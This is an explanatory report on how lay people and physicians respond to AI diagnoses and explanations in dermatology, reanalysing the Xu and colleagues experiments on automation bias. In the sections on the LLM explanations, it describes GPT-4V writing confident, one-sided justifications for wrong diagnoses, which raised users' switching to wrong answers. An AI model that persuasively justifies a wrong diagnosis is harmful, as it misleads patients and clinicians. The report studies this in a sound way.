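# How lay users and physicians respond to AI explanations in medical diagnosis

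## What is automation bias, and how is it measured when an AI explains its diagnosis?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing other evidence enough, so that users repeat the machine's errors. In medicine, the machine is now often an artificial intelligence (AI) system that suggests a diagnosis to a physician or lay user based on a photograph or a description of symptoms. Many of these systems also explain the diagnosis, sometimes in fluent prose from a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. An explanation could help people notice when the AI is wrong, or it could just make them more willing to follow it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran large experiments on this question with lay people and with primary care physicians, generalists who see skin conditions but are not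 dermatologists.

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as withdrawing a drug because prescribing software raised a false alarm. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software failed to flag, such as signing a prescription for a dangerous dose. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both against a control condition without decision support, which is needed because people overlook some dangerous prescriptions even when they work without software. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in the control condition.

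An AI that diagnoses skin images nearly always offers a diagnosis, so most of the errors in that literature are errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong suggestion. Such an error can still result in a missed cancer, as when a user accepts "harmless mole" for a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest in this situation, when the AI classifies a case as normal.

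Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas "bias" implies a fault in how the user reached the decision. Suppose a lay person cannot tell a melanoma from an ordinary mole, and knows that the AI is right five times in six. Following it every time means overrelying on it whenever it is wrong, but is still a reasonable choice. To call this automation bias, one needs some reason to think that the user ignored evidence against the AI's answer, or could have looked for such evidence and didn't. Few authors separate the two ideas this strictly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, an early review of the clinical evidence, define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation.

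### Early research

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Autopilots did not end crashes, and Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, attribute this partly to complacent crews and to imperfect automated guidance that impaired their decisions. They quote Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all that they have. Mosier and colleagues formally defined the bias as using these cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. Their definition already included omission and commission errors. In flight simulators, crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone, according to the summary in *Check the box!*, so a second person does not automatically serve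 as a check on the machine.

In medicine, concern about automation bias first focused on clinical decision support, software that gives doctors alerts or recommendations. Goddard and colleagues found that most research reported better overall performance with such software, but that the research often failed to recognise the new errors the software could introduce. According to the summary of that review in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), experience may reduce overreliance without eliminating it, confidence in one's own decision also reduces it, and a general disposition to trust, workload and time pressure increase it.

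*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) linked automation complacency, an idea related to automation bias, to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti report that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well, and linked it to "verification complexity", or how hard it is to check that the automation is performing correctly. The harder this is, the more likely users are to trust the automation unduly. High accuracy adds to the problem because users tend to stop checking a system that is usually right.

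The most useful idea in the older literature for thinking about AI diagnosis seems to be that users vary in how easily they can check a machine's answer. A pilot who doubts one instrument can often look at another, but a lay person with a photograph of a mole would need to know some dermatology to check the AI's diagnosis. An explanation is supposed to give them a way to check it.

### Four forms of AI output

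Explainable AI (XAI) methods accompany a model's output with something meant to show why the model gave it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes models that people can inspect directly, such as decision trees, from opaque models to which engineers add an explanation afterwards. Xu and colleagues compared only added explanations. Their participants saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms.

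One of their images, for example, is a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks abnormal but isn't melanoma. The AI misclassified it as melanoma.

With the prediction alone, the user would see the word "melanoma" and a confidence figure, such as 85% (an invented number), but nothing to compare with the picture. Xu and colleagues call this form "Basic", though "prediction-only" is a clearer name.

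With a heat map, the user would see a coloured overlay on the photograph. The usual method, GradCAM, computes how much the model's score for its chosen diagnosis depends on each region of the image, and colours the regions accordingly. On this mole, the colour might be strongest along the uneven edge. The user would then know that the edge affected the score, but would still have to work out which feature of the edge mattered and whether it is a sign of cancer.

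Similar-image retrieval, also called content-based image retrieval (CBIR), would show other photographs beside the mole. The software searches a labelled collection for images that the model represents as close to the present one. In the version Xu and colleagues used, the retrieved images have the same label as the prediction, so for this mole the user would see a set of melanomas. A benign mole that looked just as similar would not appear, which makes the comparison one-sided in the cases where the AI is wrong.

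An LLM explanation would give reasons in ordinary language. For this image, the text included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half", with similar remarks on colour and border. These remarks resemble the checklist physicians use for melanoma, which covers asymmetry, irregular borders, multiple colours, and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser's. The remark on shape may accurately describe an abnormal mole, but the error is inferring cancer from that description, and a reader without training is unlikely to spot it.

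An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a separate model that processes both images and text, produced the explanation. The explanation reads like the reasoning that led to the diagnosis, but GPT-4V wrote it afterward to justify the diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An AI can improve users' accuracy even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad advice. Suppose that users get 60% of diagnoses right alone and 80% right with an AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they could have reached the same score by copying its every answer. To find out whether users copied the AI or judged its advice, an experimenter has to record the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer for every case. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes.

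| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer: overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice: underreliance |
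| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer despite the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong, perhaps with the AI's encouragement |

Wrong advice can cost a user a right answer only if the user had one to begin with. Likewise, right advice can rescue only a user who started out wrong. This suggests two rates, each with its own denominator:

- The rate of switching to wrong advice, *s*, is the number of cases in which the user gave up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong.
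- The rate of accepting right advice, *a*, is the number of cases in which the user moved to the right answer after right advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right.

An ideal user would have an *s* of zero and an *a* of 100%. In an open-ended task, a user may also switch from a right answer to a third diagnosis that the AI never proposed, and a strict count would exclude these cases from *s*. This can't happen when the only options are melanoma and mole.

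Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use the same scheme, which they take from Schemmer and colleagues. They call *a* relative AI reliance and 1 − *s*, the share of right answers kept, relative self-reliance. Their 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw answers and sources from an LLM system called CORA and could revise their own answers. Of the 736 answers, 521 (70.8%) were right before the advice and 608 (82.6%) were right after it.

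In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and physicians accepted the advice in 110 of them (64.3%). In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up their right answer in 17 (35.4%). The average gain of nearly 12 percentage points came despite these losses. In all, physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so six of those changes came on questions where CORA was also right. People sometimes change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the advice, and a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any AI would show how often this happens.

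Whether a switching rate of 35.4% counts as automation bias depends on how strictly the term is defined. Chanda and colleagues think it does not, because physicians who deferred indiscriminately would have kept close to none of their correct answers, and these physicians kept nearly two thirds. If the term means only a tendency to over-rely on the AI, the 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned are enough to raise the possibility of bias. The estimate is imprecise because a fairly accurate AI makes few errors that physicians could wrongly follow. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers kept is 51% to 78%, which corresponds to a switching rate of about 22% to 49%.

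Two people can rely on an AI very differently and still get the same final score. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each judge the same 100 moles. Alone, both are right on the same 60, and the AI is right on 80. Anna then follows the AI every time. Ben follows it on 21 of the 30 moles where he was wrong and it was right, and on only one of the 10 where he was right and it was wrong. Both finish with 80 correct answers.

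| First answer and AI advice | Cases | Anna right at the end | Ben right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First answer wrong, AI right | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| First answer right, AI wrong | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both finish at 80%. Anna's *a* and *s* are both 100%; Ben's are 70% and 10%. If users change their answers only in response to the AI, the gain in accuracy is

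gain = *a* × (share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice) − *s* × (share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice).

For Anna this is 1 × 0.30 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.20, and for Ben it is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.20. Many other pairs of rates would give the same result.

The difference becomes visible when the AI gets worse, as it might on images unlike those in its training data. Suppose it is right on only 40 of 100 new cases and everything else stays in proportion. Working alone, Anna and Ben each still get five eighths of the AI-right cases and half of the AI-wrong cases right, which makes 55 in all. With the AI, Anna follows all its advice and drops to 40, fewer than she would get alone. Ben, whose two rates stay the same, gets about 62.

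Many experiments report how accuracy changed on AI-right cases and on AI-wrong cases, rather than *a* and *s*. This is far better than a single average, but it can still mislead. On the same assumption as before, the drop in accuracy on AI-wrong cases equals *s* multiplied by the share of those cases that users had right at first. A group that starts with 10% of them right cannot lose more than 10 percentage points, even if every member gives way to the AI every time. A small drop may therefore mean that users resisted the AI, or only that they had few correct answers to lose.

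The full table also requires the diagnosis each user made before seeing the AI's. Experimenters collect this diagnosis in a Human-First workflow. In an AI-First workflow, users see the AI's suggestion from the start, so experimenters have to infer overreliance by comparing them with people who worked without it.

### Confidence, ranked diagnoses and skin tone

Calibration is how well a user's confidence tracks whether the answer is correct. When well-calibrated people say they are 90% sure, they are right about 90% of the time. Calibration matters because people who are confident in a wrong answer are less likely to seek a second opinion. Xu and colleagues assess it through the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is a somewhat weaker test. Someone who reports 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one would show a perfect correlation while being far too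 sure of the wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) uses the word differently, calling clinicians' reliance on AI calibrated when they form a hypothesis first and then verify any disagreement.

Physicians often list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, so scoring has to account for where the correct one appears. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is listed first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first three. If a patient has pityriasis rosea, a common and harmless rash, a physician who writes "eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease" is scored as correct only on top-3 accuracy. The two measures also capture different degrees of reliance on the AI. A physician can hedge by adding the AI's suggestion in second place, below her own diagnosis, which may raise her top-3 accuracy but does not change her top-1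 accuracy.

Most studies measure skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis by AI, describes its six ordered steps, from type I, the palest skin, which always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, the darkest, which never burns. Skin tone affects diagnosis because it changes how visible signs look. Redness, an early sign of infection and burns, often looks purple, brown or grey on types V and VI. Xu and colleagues count types I to IV as light and types V and VI as dark. The skin-tone gap is accuracy on images of light skin minus accuracy on those of dark skin, in percentage points, and its size depends partly on where a study divides light from dark.

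### The claim behind explanations

The case for explanations rests on the hope that users can check the AI's diagnosis. Zewe writes in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that explainable AI should help users know when to trust a prediction. This is plausible, since a user who is told that the two halves of a mole do not match can look at the mole, whereas a user who sees only "melanoma, 85%" can only accept or reject it. Hildt also finds it plausible that explainability has benefits in medicine, but adds that empirical data on them are scarce.

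An experiment can test whether explanations help users check the AI by comparing users who see only its prediction with users who also see an explanation. If explanations help with checking, the second group should switch to wrong advice less often and accept right advice at least as often. If explanations only persuade, the second group should accept both right and wrong advice more often, and average accuracy will still improve as long as the AI is right often enough.

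## How did the main experiment compare lay people with physicians?

Xu and colleagues ran two online studies that shared a structure but used different tasks. In Study 1, 623 lay people judged whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a nevus (mole). In Study 2, 153 primary care physicians (PCPs) and 320 medical students typed in diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. These design figures come from the preprint, which appeared in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the article on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Columbia DBMI's news article on the published version, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports nearly 800 participants, consistent with the preprint's 776 lay people and physicians.

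| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 lay people | 153 PCPs, 320 medical students |
| Task | Choose melanoma or nevus | Type in the three most likely diagnoses |
| Images per person | 12 | 12 |
| AI suggestions per person | Always 10 right, 2 wrong | On average 9.5 right, 2.5 wrong |
| Score from copying the AI | 83.3% | 79.2% on average |
| Score from random guessing | 50% | Close to zero |

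### Participants and tasks

The lay participants were recruited from Facebook groups and Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They were 33 years old on average and had no medical background. Before the test, they read an introduction to melanoma and the "ABCDE" rule, a checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (change over time). They then answered two practice questions and received feedback explaining the right answers.

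Each participant saw 12 photographs from a pool of 82. Half the pool showed melanomas and half showed nevi (benign moles), with equal numbers of images of light and dark skin. Melanoma is far rarer among the moles that people worry about at home, so lay people's accuracy in Study 1 doesn't indicate how well they would do with their own photographs.

For Study 2, the researchers recruited PCPs through Boston Medical Center, Stanford University and four online platforms. On average, the PCPs were 34 years old and had practiced for six years. Some of their background data look unreliable, because the preprint's statistical tables include an age group under 18 and overlapping categories for years of experience. In both studies, the researchers included attention checks and removed people who averaged less than 10 seconds or more than five minutes per image.

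Physicians and students had to give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they saw. They typed three entries into text boxes that suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. They also said whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist, order a biopsy, or both. Two of the paper's authors with medical expertise then graded every entry by hand.

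Ten of the 12 images each person saw came from four diseases:

- atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema
- pityriasis rosea
- Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that often begins with a spreading rash
- cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (CTCL), a cancer of immune cells that appears in the skin and can look like eczema.

The other two images came from a set of 30 common skin conditions. Xu and colleagues say they chose the four main diseases because an earlier experiment, in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), found the largest accuracy differences between light and dark skin for these four. The preprint says the image pool for Study 2 had 182 images, but its counts by disease add up to 282.

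### Eight conditions and two answers per image

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight conditions, which combined four forms of AI output (prediction-only, heat map, similar images and LLM explanation) with two workflows (Human-First and AI-First). The design was between-subjects, so each person saw one form of output in one workflow for all 12 images. This prevents habits formed with one kind of explanation from affecting how people respond to another, but it leaves fewer people in each condition. If the assignment came out even, each condition had about 78 lay people and 19 physicians. At 2.5 AI errors per physician, wrong advice could have misled a physician on about 48 occasions per condition.

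Human-First users diagnosed each image alone and rated their confidence, then did both again after seeing the AI's output. AI-First users gave their first answer with the output available, then reconsidered the case without it and answered again. Xu and colleagues added this second answer so that people in both workflows would make the same number of decisions.

In the second round, Human-First users gave their final answer with the AI's output on the screen, while AI-First users had to rely on their memory of it.

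Only the Human-First group allows a comparison of the same person with and without AI. It had about 310 lay people and 76 physicians if participants were assigned evenly. The preprint correctly reports 14,952 lay decisions and 3,672 physician diagnoses, but these totals count both rounds of both workflows, and each person's 24 answers are not independent. The researchers accounted for this dependence with linear mixed models, a kind of regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person.

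These models also adjust for characteristics such as age, gender and race, and for answers to a questionnaire on "human-AI collaboration experience", which asked participants, for example, how far they agreed that they could trust the AI system. Adjusting for these answers is questionable because participants gave them after finishing the 12 images. If a fluent explanation made someone trust the AI more, that trust is part of the explanation's effect, and a model that holds trust constant could hide some of it. Physicians and students also rated statements about open-mindedness and solved three short puzzles as a test of critical thinking, and most of the physician models adjust for those scores.

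### How accurate was the AI?

The team trained its own image classifiers on photographs from 16 public and private datasets, which totalled 108,585 images after removing duplicates. Dermatology datasets contain few images of dark skin, and only 2,420 (13.2%) of the 18,265 images in which experts had labelled skin tone showed Fitzpatrick types V or VI. For the other images, the team estimated skin tone from the colour of the skin pixels. It used these rougher labels for training but not for the images that participants saw.

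A classifier trained mostly on light skin tends to do worse on dark skin, so the researchers compared several training methods meant to reduce the difference. They chose one that trains two networks against each other. The first turns each image into numerical features and uses them for the diagnosis, while the second predicts the patient's skin tone from the same features. Training adjusts the first network to diagnose well while making skin tone hard for the second to predict. The features then carry less information about skin tone, which makes it harder for the classifier to treat light and dark skin differently.

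This worked well for the melanoma task. The Study 1 classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.850, which is the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on nevi. It scored 0.852 on light skin and 0.831 on dark skin, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points for a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The researchers sampled images so that each lay participant saw 10 correct suggestions and two incorrect ones, an accuracy of 83.3%, which is close to the classifier's real accuracy.

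In Study 2 the AI that participants saw was much better than the one the team had built. It worked in two stages: a primary model chose between the four main diseases and "other", and a secondary model picked one of the 30 remaining conditions whenever the primary model chose "other". The primary model's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 0.478, and the secondary model's was 0.141. Participants nevertheless saw an AI that was right 79.2% of the time, because the researchers selected the images accordingly. Each person saw:

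- eight images of the main diseases that the AI had diagnosed correctly, two for each disease
- two images of the main diseases that it had diagnosed incorrectly
- two images of other conditions, on which it was right 1.5 times on average.

With a balanced accuracy of 0.478, the AI would have been right on about five of the ten main-disease images, rather than eight.

Selecting images this way exposes all participants to nearly the same number of errors, so differences between conditions cannot come from some people having had a more accurate AI. The suggestions were also the classifier's real outputs for those images, so nobody had to invent plausible mistakes. But Study 2 measures how physicians work with an AI that is right about four times in five, and does not show what would happen if they used this classifier on ordinary patients. Selection may also have changed which kinds of images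 people saw, as well as how many of the suggestions were right. A weak classifier probably succeeds most often on typical examples of a disease, which would make its correct suggestions easier for a physician to recognise.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, told Zewe that the team was "able to train very good AI models for this setting". She was talking about the non-experts, and her description fits the melanoma classifier but not the models behind Study 2.

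### How the team produced the explanations

The heat maps came from the last layer of the classifier. Similar-image retrieval showed the two closest matches in the training images with the same skin tone and the closest match with the opposite skin tone.

For the LLM explanations, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4V each photograph and the classifier's diagnosis. In Study 1, they instructed it to explain to a lay person why that diagnosis had been made, referring to the image and being as brief as possible. GPT-4V was to write only bullet points, following the ABCDE rule but skipping any letter without visual evidence and listing only criteria it was certain of. The researchers also instructed it not to refuse and added that nobody would use the text for medical advice.

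The prompt for Study 2 was nearly the same, but it described the reader as a medical expert with basic knowledge of dermatology and left out the ABCDE rule, which applies only to melanoma. It also described the image as showing an inflammatory disease, which is wrong for CTCL because CTCL is a cancer.

When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V received the wrong label and the same instructions. The instruction to list only certain criteria could shorten the list of reasons, perhaps to a single bullet point, but the prompt gave GPT-4V no way to present evidence against the diagnosis or suggest a different one. Suppose the classifier labels a nevus as melanoma, and the mole has an uneven border but a single colour and a symmetrical shape. A dermatologist who wanted to help the patient judge the diagnosis would mention all three features. Under this prompt, GPT-4V would most naturally mention only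 the border.

The LLM condition therefore tests how people respond to a short, one-sided justification. This is realistic because a developer could easily add such text to an existing classifier. But it differs from asking a chatbot what a mole might be, where the same model makes the diagnosis and can list several possibilities or state that the diagnosis is uncertain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. If LLM explanations mislead people more than heat maps do, the cause could be this tone, the use of words, or both. Another condition, in which GPT-4V gave reasons for and against the diagnosis, would have helped to separate these two causes.

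The team used the first explanation that GPT-4V generated for each image, without editing it. They judged that the explanations rarely described features that were absent from the image, and more often cited a criterion that the image met only partly or did not show clearly.

### Rating the explanations

Three dermatologists, each with at least two years of experience, rated the heat maps, retrieved images and LLM texts on two five-point scales, one for correctness (how accurate the explanation was for that image) and one for informativeness (how much it could support a diagnosis). The team averaged the three ratings and classed an explanation as high quality if it scored at least 3 on both scales, and as low quality otherwise. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the dermatologists may have found many of the "high quality" explanations only adequate.

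The three dermatologists who rated the explanations often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between several raters, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, which Xu and colleagues describe as fair to moderate. Three other dermatologists would probably have classified a good number of the explanations differently, which makes it harder to detect a real difference between the effects of high-quality and low-quality explanations.

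An explanation could also be rated high-quality when the diagnosis was wrong. The preprint shows examples of this in all three forms, so the rating does not measure whether an explanation would lead a user to the right answer.

### Who counts as deferential?

Xu and colleagues wanted to compare averages and also identify people who followed the AI too readily. They call a participant deferential if their final answers were correct only on cases where the AI was correct. The AI was wrong on two cases in Study 1, and anyone who got at least one of them right counts as non-deferential.

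This measure is crude because each person saw so few AI errors. A lay user who ignored the AI and had a 60% chance of being right on each of the two images it got wrong would miss both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so about one in six such users would be counted as deferential. The problem is worse in the open-ended task, where a physician who could name the disease in only one in ten such cases would miss two of them 81% of the time, with or without an AI.

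The label can also miss people who defer. Someone who followed the AI on 11 images and correctly overruled it on the twelfth would count as non-deferential. The preprint sometimes calls the deferential group "fully compliant" with the AI, but a person could reject several right suggestions and still belong to the group, as long as they answered none of the cases the AI got wrong correctly. The switching rate *s* avoids these problems because it uses each person's first answer, but each person saw only two AI errors, so one can estimate it only for groups.

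### Limits of the comparison

The researchers state that the two studies are not directly comparable. Lay people and physicians differed in expertise, but also in the diseases they diagnosed, the classifier they used, and the prompt used to generate the explanations they read. Lay people chose between two answers, while physicians had to produce one from memory. This matters most when the AI was wrong, because people get fewer open-ended questions right to begin with, so their accuracy has less room to fall. If the two groups lost different amounts of accuracy in those cases, the difference could come from the task as much as from medical training.

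Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so the experiment also included medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. A difference between students and physicians therefore can't come from the task. But students have a good deal of medical knowledge, so comparing them with physicians cannot show how a lay person would have done. No participant did both tasks, and a cleaner design would have had some physicians judge melanomas and nevi alongside the lay participants.

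Neither group had any information about the patient beyond the photograph. In a clinic, a physician who suspected Lyme disease would ask about tick bites, and one who suspected CTCL would ask how long the rash had been there. The answers would let the physician check the AI's suggestion against evidence the AI hadn't used. Xu and colleagues defend the photograph-only task as similar to telehealth, in which patients send pictures through a messaging system, but a physician there can usually write back with a question or read the patient's record. The lay task was also artificial because people at home only have to decide whether to see a doctor, not whether they have melanoma or a nevus.

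The tutorial may have affected how lay people responded to the LLM in particular. It taught them the ABCDE rule, which GPT-4V was instructed to use to justify its diagnoses. This could have helped them check the explanations, since they knew what to look for when the text mentioned an uneven border. It could also have made the explanations more convincing, because they matched what a trustworthy source had taught them a few minutes earlier. Someone who photographs a mole at home without a tutorial might be less able to check the explanation, or less impressed by it.

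The team collected the data between March and September 2024, using a version of GPT-4V from that year. Newer models may describe skin images more accurately and argue more persuasively for a wrong diagnosis they are told to justify. Participants also used the AI on only 12 images. Physicians who use such a tool every day could learn where it fails, or stop checking its answers.

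## What did AI explanations do to lay users' accuracy?

Lay people got more diagnoses right with the AI's help, but fewer than if they had copied all its answers. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, a gain of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.4). Out of 12 images, people went from about 8.4 right answers to 9.1, while the AI got 10 right.

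These figures compare people's answers before and after they saw the AI's output. No group reconsidered its answers without seeing that output, so part of the gain could come from looking at each photograph twice.

### False alarms fell, but missed cancers did not

Nearly all of the gain came from nevi, the harmless moles. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi and by 0.5 points on melanomas (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.3, p = 0.553). The melanoma gain was not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Zewe, writing about the published article, also attributes the improvement mostly to non-cancerous moles.

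The AI prevented about 11 false alarms (moles called melanomas) per 100 moles, but left the number of missed cancers (melanomas called moles) about the same. Suppose people check 1,000 spots on their skin, 10 of which are melanomas. If the effects carried over, there would be about 110 fewer false alarms, but on average less than one additional melanoma would be found. Fewer false alarms mean less worry and fewer needless appointments, but people check their moles mainly to find cancer.

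One possible reason is that lay people already recognised most of the melanomas. The regression models put accuracy before the AI's advice at 83% on melanomas and 45% on nevi. These estimates are for the reference person with whom the models compare everyone else, not averages, but they suggest that people who had just read a tutorial on melanoma tended to suspect it too often. Another possible reason is that the AI made more of its errors on melanomas, so that its wrong advice caused some people to miss melanomas while its correct advice helped others catch them. The preprint's text and tables do not give the split of the AI's errors between melanomas and nevi. They also give separate results for melanomas and nevi only with all four forms of output combined, so it is unclear whether LLM explanations in particular changed how many melanomas people missed.

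### Right advice and wrong advice

Lay users' accuracy rose on average. It rose more on images where the AI was right and fell on images where it was wrong. Both the gain and the loss were largest with LLM explanations.

| Form of AI output | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
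| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The overall change is positive in every row because each person saw 10 right suggestions and only two wrong ones. With LLM explanations, people gained about 1.34 right answers on the 10 images with right suggestions and lost about 0.42 on the other two, a net gain of 0.92. With the prediction alone, they gained 0.86 and lost 0.29, a net gain of 0.57.

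The same calculation works for an AI of any accuracy. If *q* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

net effect = *q* × (gain when right) − (1 − *q*) × (loss when wrong).

For the LLM condition at *q* = 10/12, the formula gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points, which matches the reported figure. The next table applies the formula to other levels of accuracy, assuming the gains and losses stay the same as in the experiment.

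| AI accuracy | Net effect, prediction-only | Net effect, LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 points | +10.0 points |
| 83.3% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 points | +7.7 points |
| 70% | +1.6 points | +3.1 points |
| 60% | −0.7 points | −0.4 points |
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |

LLM explanations raise users' average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)), and the prediction alone raises it when the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. LLM explanations give a better average result than the prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 57.5% of the time. Below that level, both lower users' accuracy, and LLM explanations lower it more.

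On these numbers, whenever the AI is accurate enough for its output to help lay users on average, the LLM explanations that Xu and colleagues call a "double-edged sword" do more good than harm to average accuracy. The case against the explanations has to rest on something else, such as wrong advice doing more damage than right advice does good, or the AI being much less accurate in use than its developers believe.

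Assuming constant effects probably makes these break-even points too low. A weaker AI would also fail on easier images, which users more often get right on their own, so its wrong advice would turn more right answers into wrong ones. But users who noticed the AI making obvious mistakes might stop following it. The calculation also counts every error equally. A developer who cared mainly about missed melanomas would need the gains and losses for melanomas alone.

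### Does wrong advice hurt more than right advice helps?

Ghassemi told Zewe that users lose more accuracy when the model is wrong than they gain when it is right. This is true per image. In every condition, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.7 times as many points on images the AI got wrong as it rose on images the AI got right.

Participants seem to have been somewhat more willing to accept right advice than wrong advice, even though wrong advice lowered their accuracy more than right advice raised it. People who are right about 70% of the time on their own can lose up to 70 percentage points when the advice is wrong, but can gain only up to 30 when it is right. If they accepted the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements whether it was right or wrong, they would lose about 2.3 points for every point gained. Participants in the experiment lost less than that per point gained.

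Dividing each change in accuracy by the largest change possible in that direction gives rough estimates of *a*, the rate of accepting right advice, and *s*, the rate of switching to wrong advice. The estimates below assume that unaided accuracy was 69.7% in every condition, both on images the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

| Form of AI output | Wrong answers corrected after right advice (*a*) | Right answers given up after wrong advice (*s*) |
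|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 28% | 21% |
| Heat map | 31% | 22% |
| Similar images | 36% | 24% |
| LLM explanation | 44% | 30% |

On these estimates, right advice changed people's minds more often than wrong advice in all four conditions. LLM explanations raised both rates by about half compared with the prediction alone. This fits better with the explanations persuading people than with helping them check the advice, which should have lowered *s*, the rate for wrong advice.

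The assumption about unaided accuracy is the weak point because the preprint's text and tables do not break that accuracy down by whether the AI was right. People may also do worse on the images the AI gets wrong. Xu and colleagues observe that the AI did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the photograph. They show some images on which people did better than the AI, but these are selected examples. If unaided people were right on only half of the images the AI got wrong, the LLM estimates would become 51% for *a* and 42% for *s*, and right advice would still come out ahead. The order would reverse for LLM explanations only if unaided accuracy on those images was below about 38%.

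That is worse than guessing, so the images themselves would have to mislead people. Some of them quite possibly do. A harmless mole with a ragged edge and several colours looks like melanoma to anyone who has just learned the ABCDE rule, and people may call it melanoma before they see the AI's prediction. A reanalysis of the study's data could settle this by calculating people's unaided accuracy on the two sets of images.

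The same estimates also suggest that participants missed more right answers through underreliance than they lost through overreliance. A typical person in the LLM condition would start with about three wrong answers on the 10 images the AI got right, correct 1.3 of them and leave 1.7 wrong despite right advice. On the two images the AI got wrong, the same person would give up about 0.4 right answers. This is why users with AI still scored below the AI alone. The comparison depends on the AI being right five times in six, and an answer lost to bad advice may be a missed cancer. Still, it would be misleading to say these lay users simply believed whatever the AI told them.

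### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The experiment gives strong evidence that lay users' accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. When users saw only the AI's prediction, the change in their accuracy was an estimated 23.3 points higher on images the AI got right than on images it got wrong (confidence interval 15.8 to 30.7). There is weaker evidence that LLM explanations increased this dependence.

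With the prediction alone, lay users' accuracy rose 8.6 points on images the AI got right and fell 14.6 points on images it got wrong, a gap of 23.2 points. With LLM explanations, the gap was 34.5 points. The 11.3-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), but its confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 21.6 points, so the true effect could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

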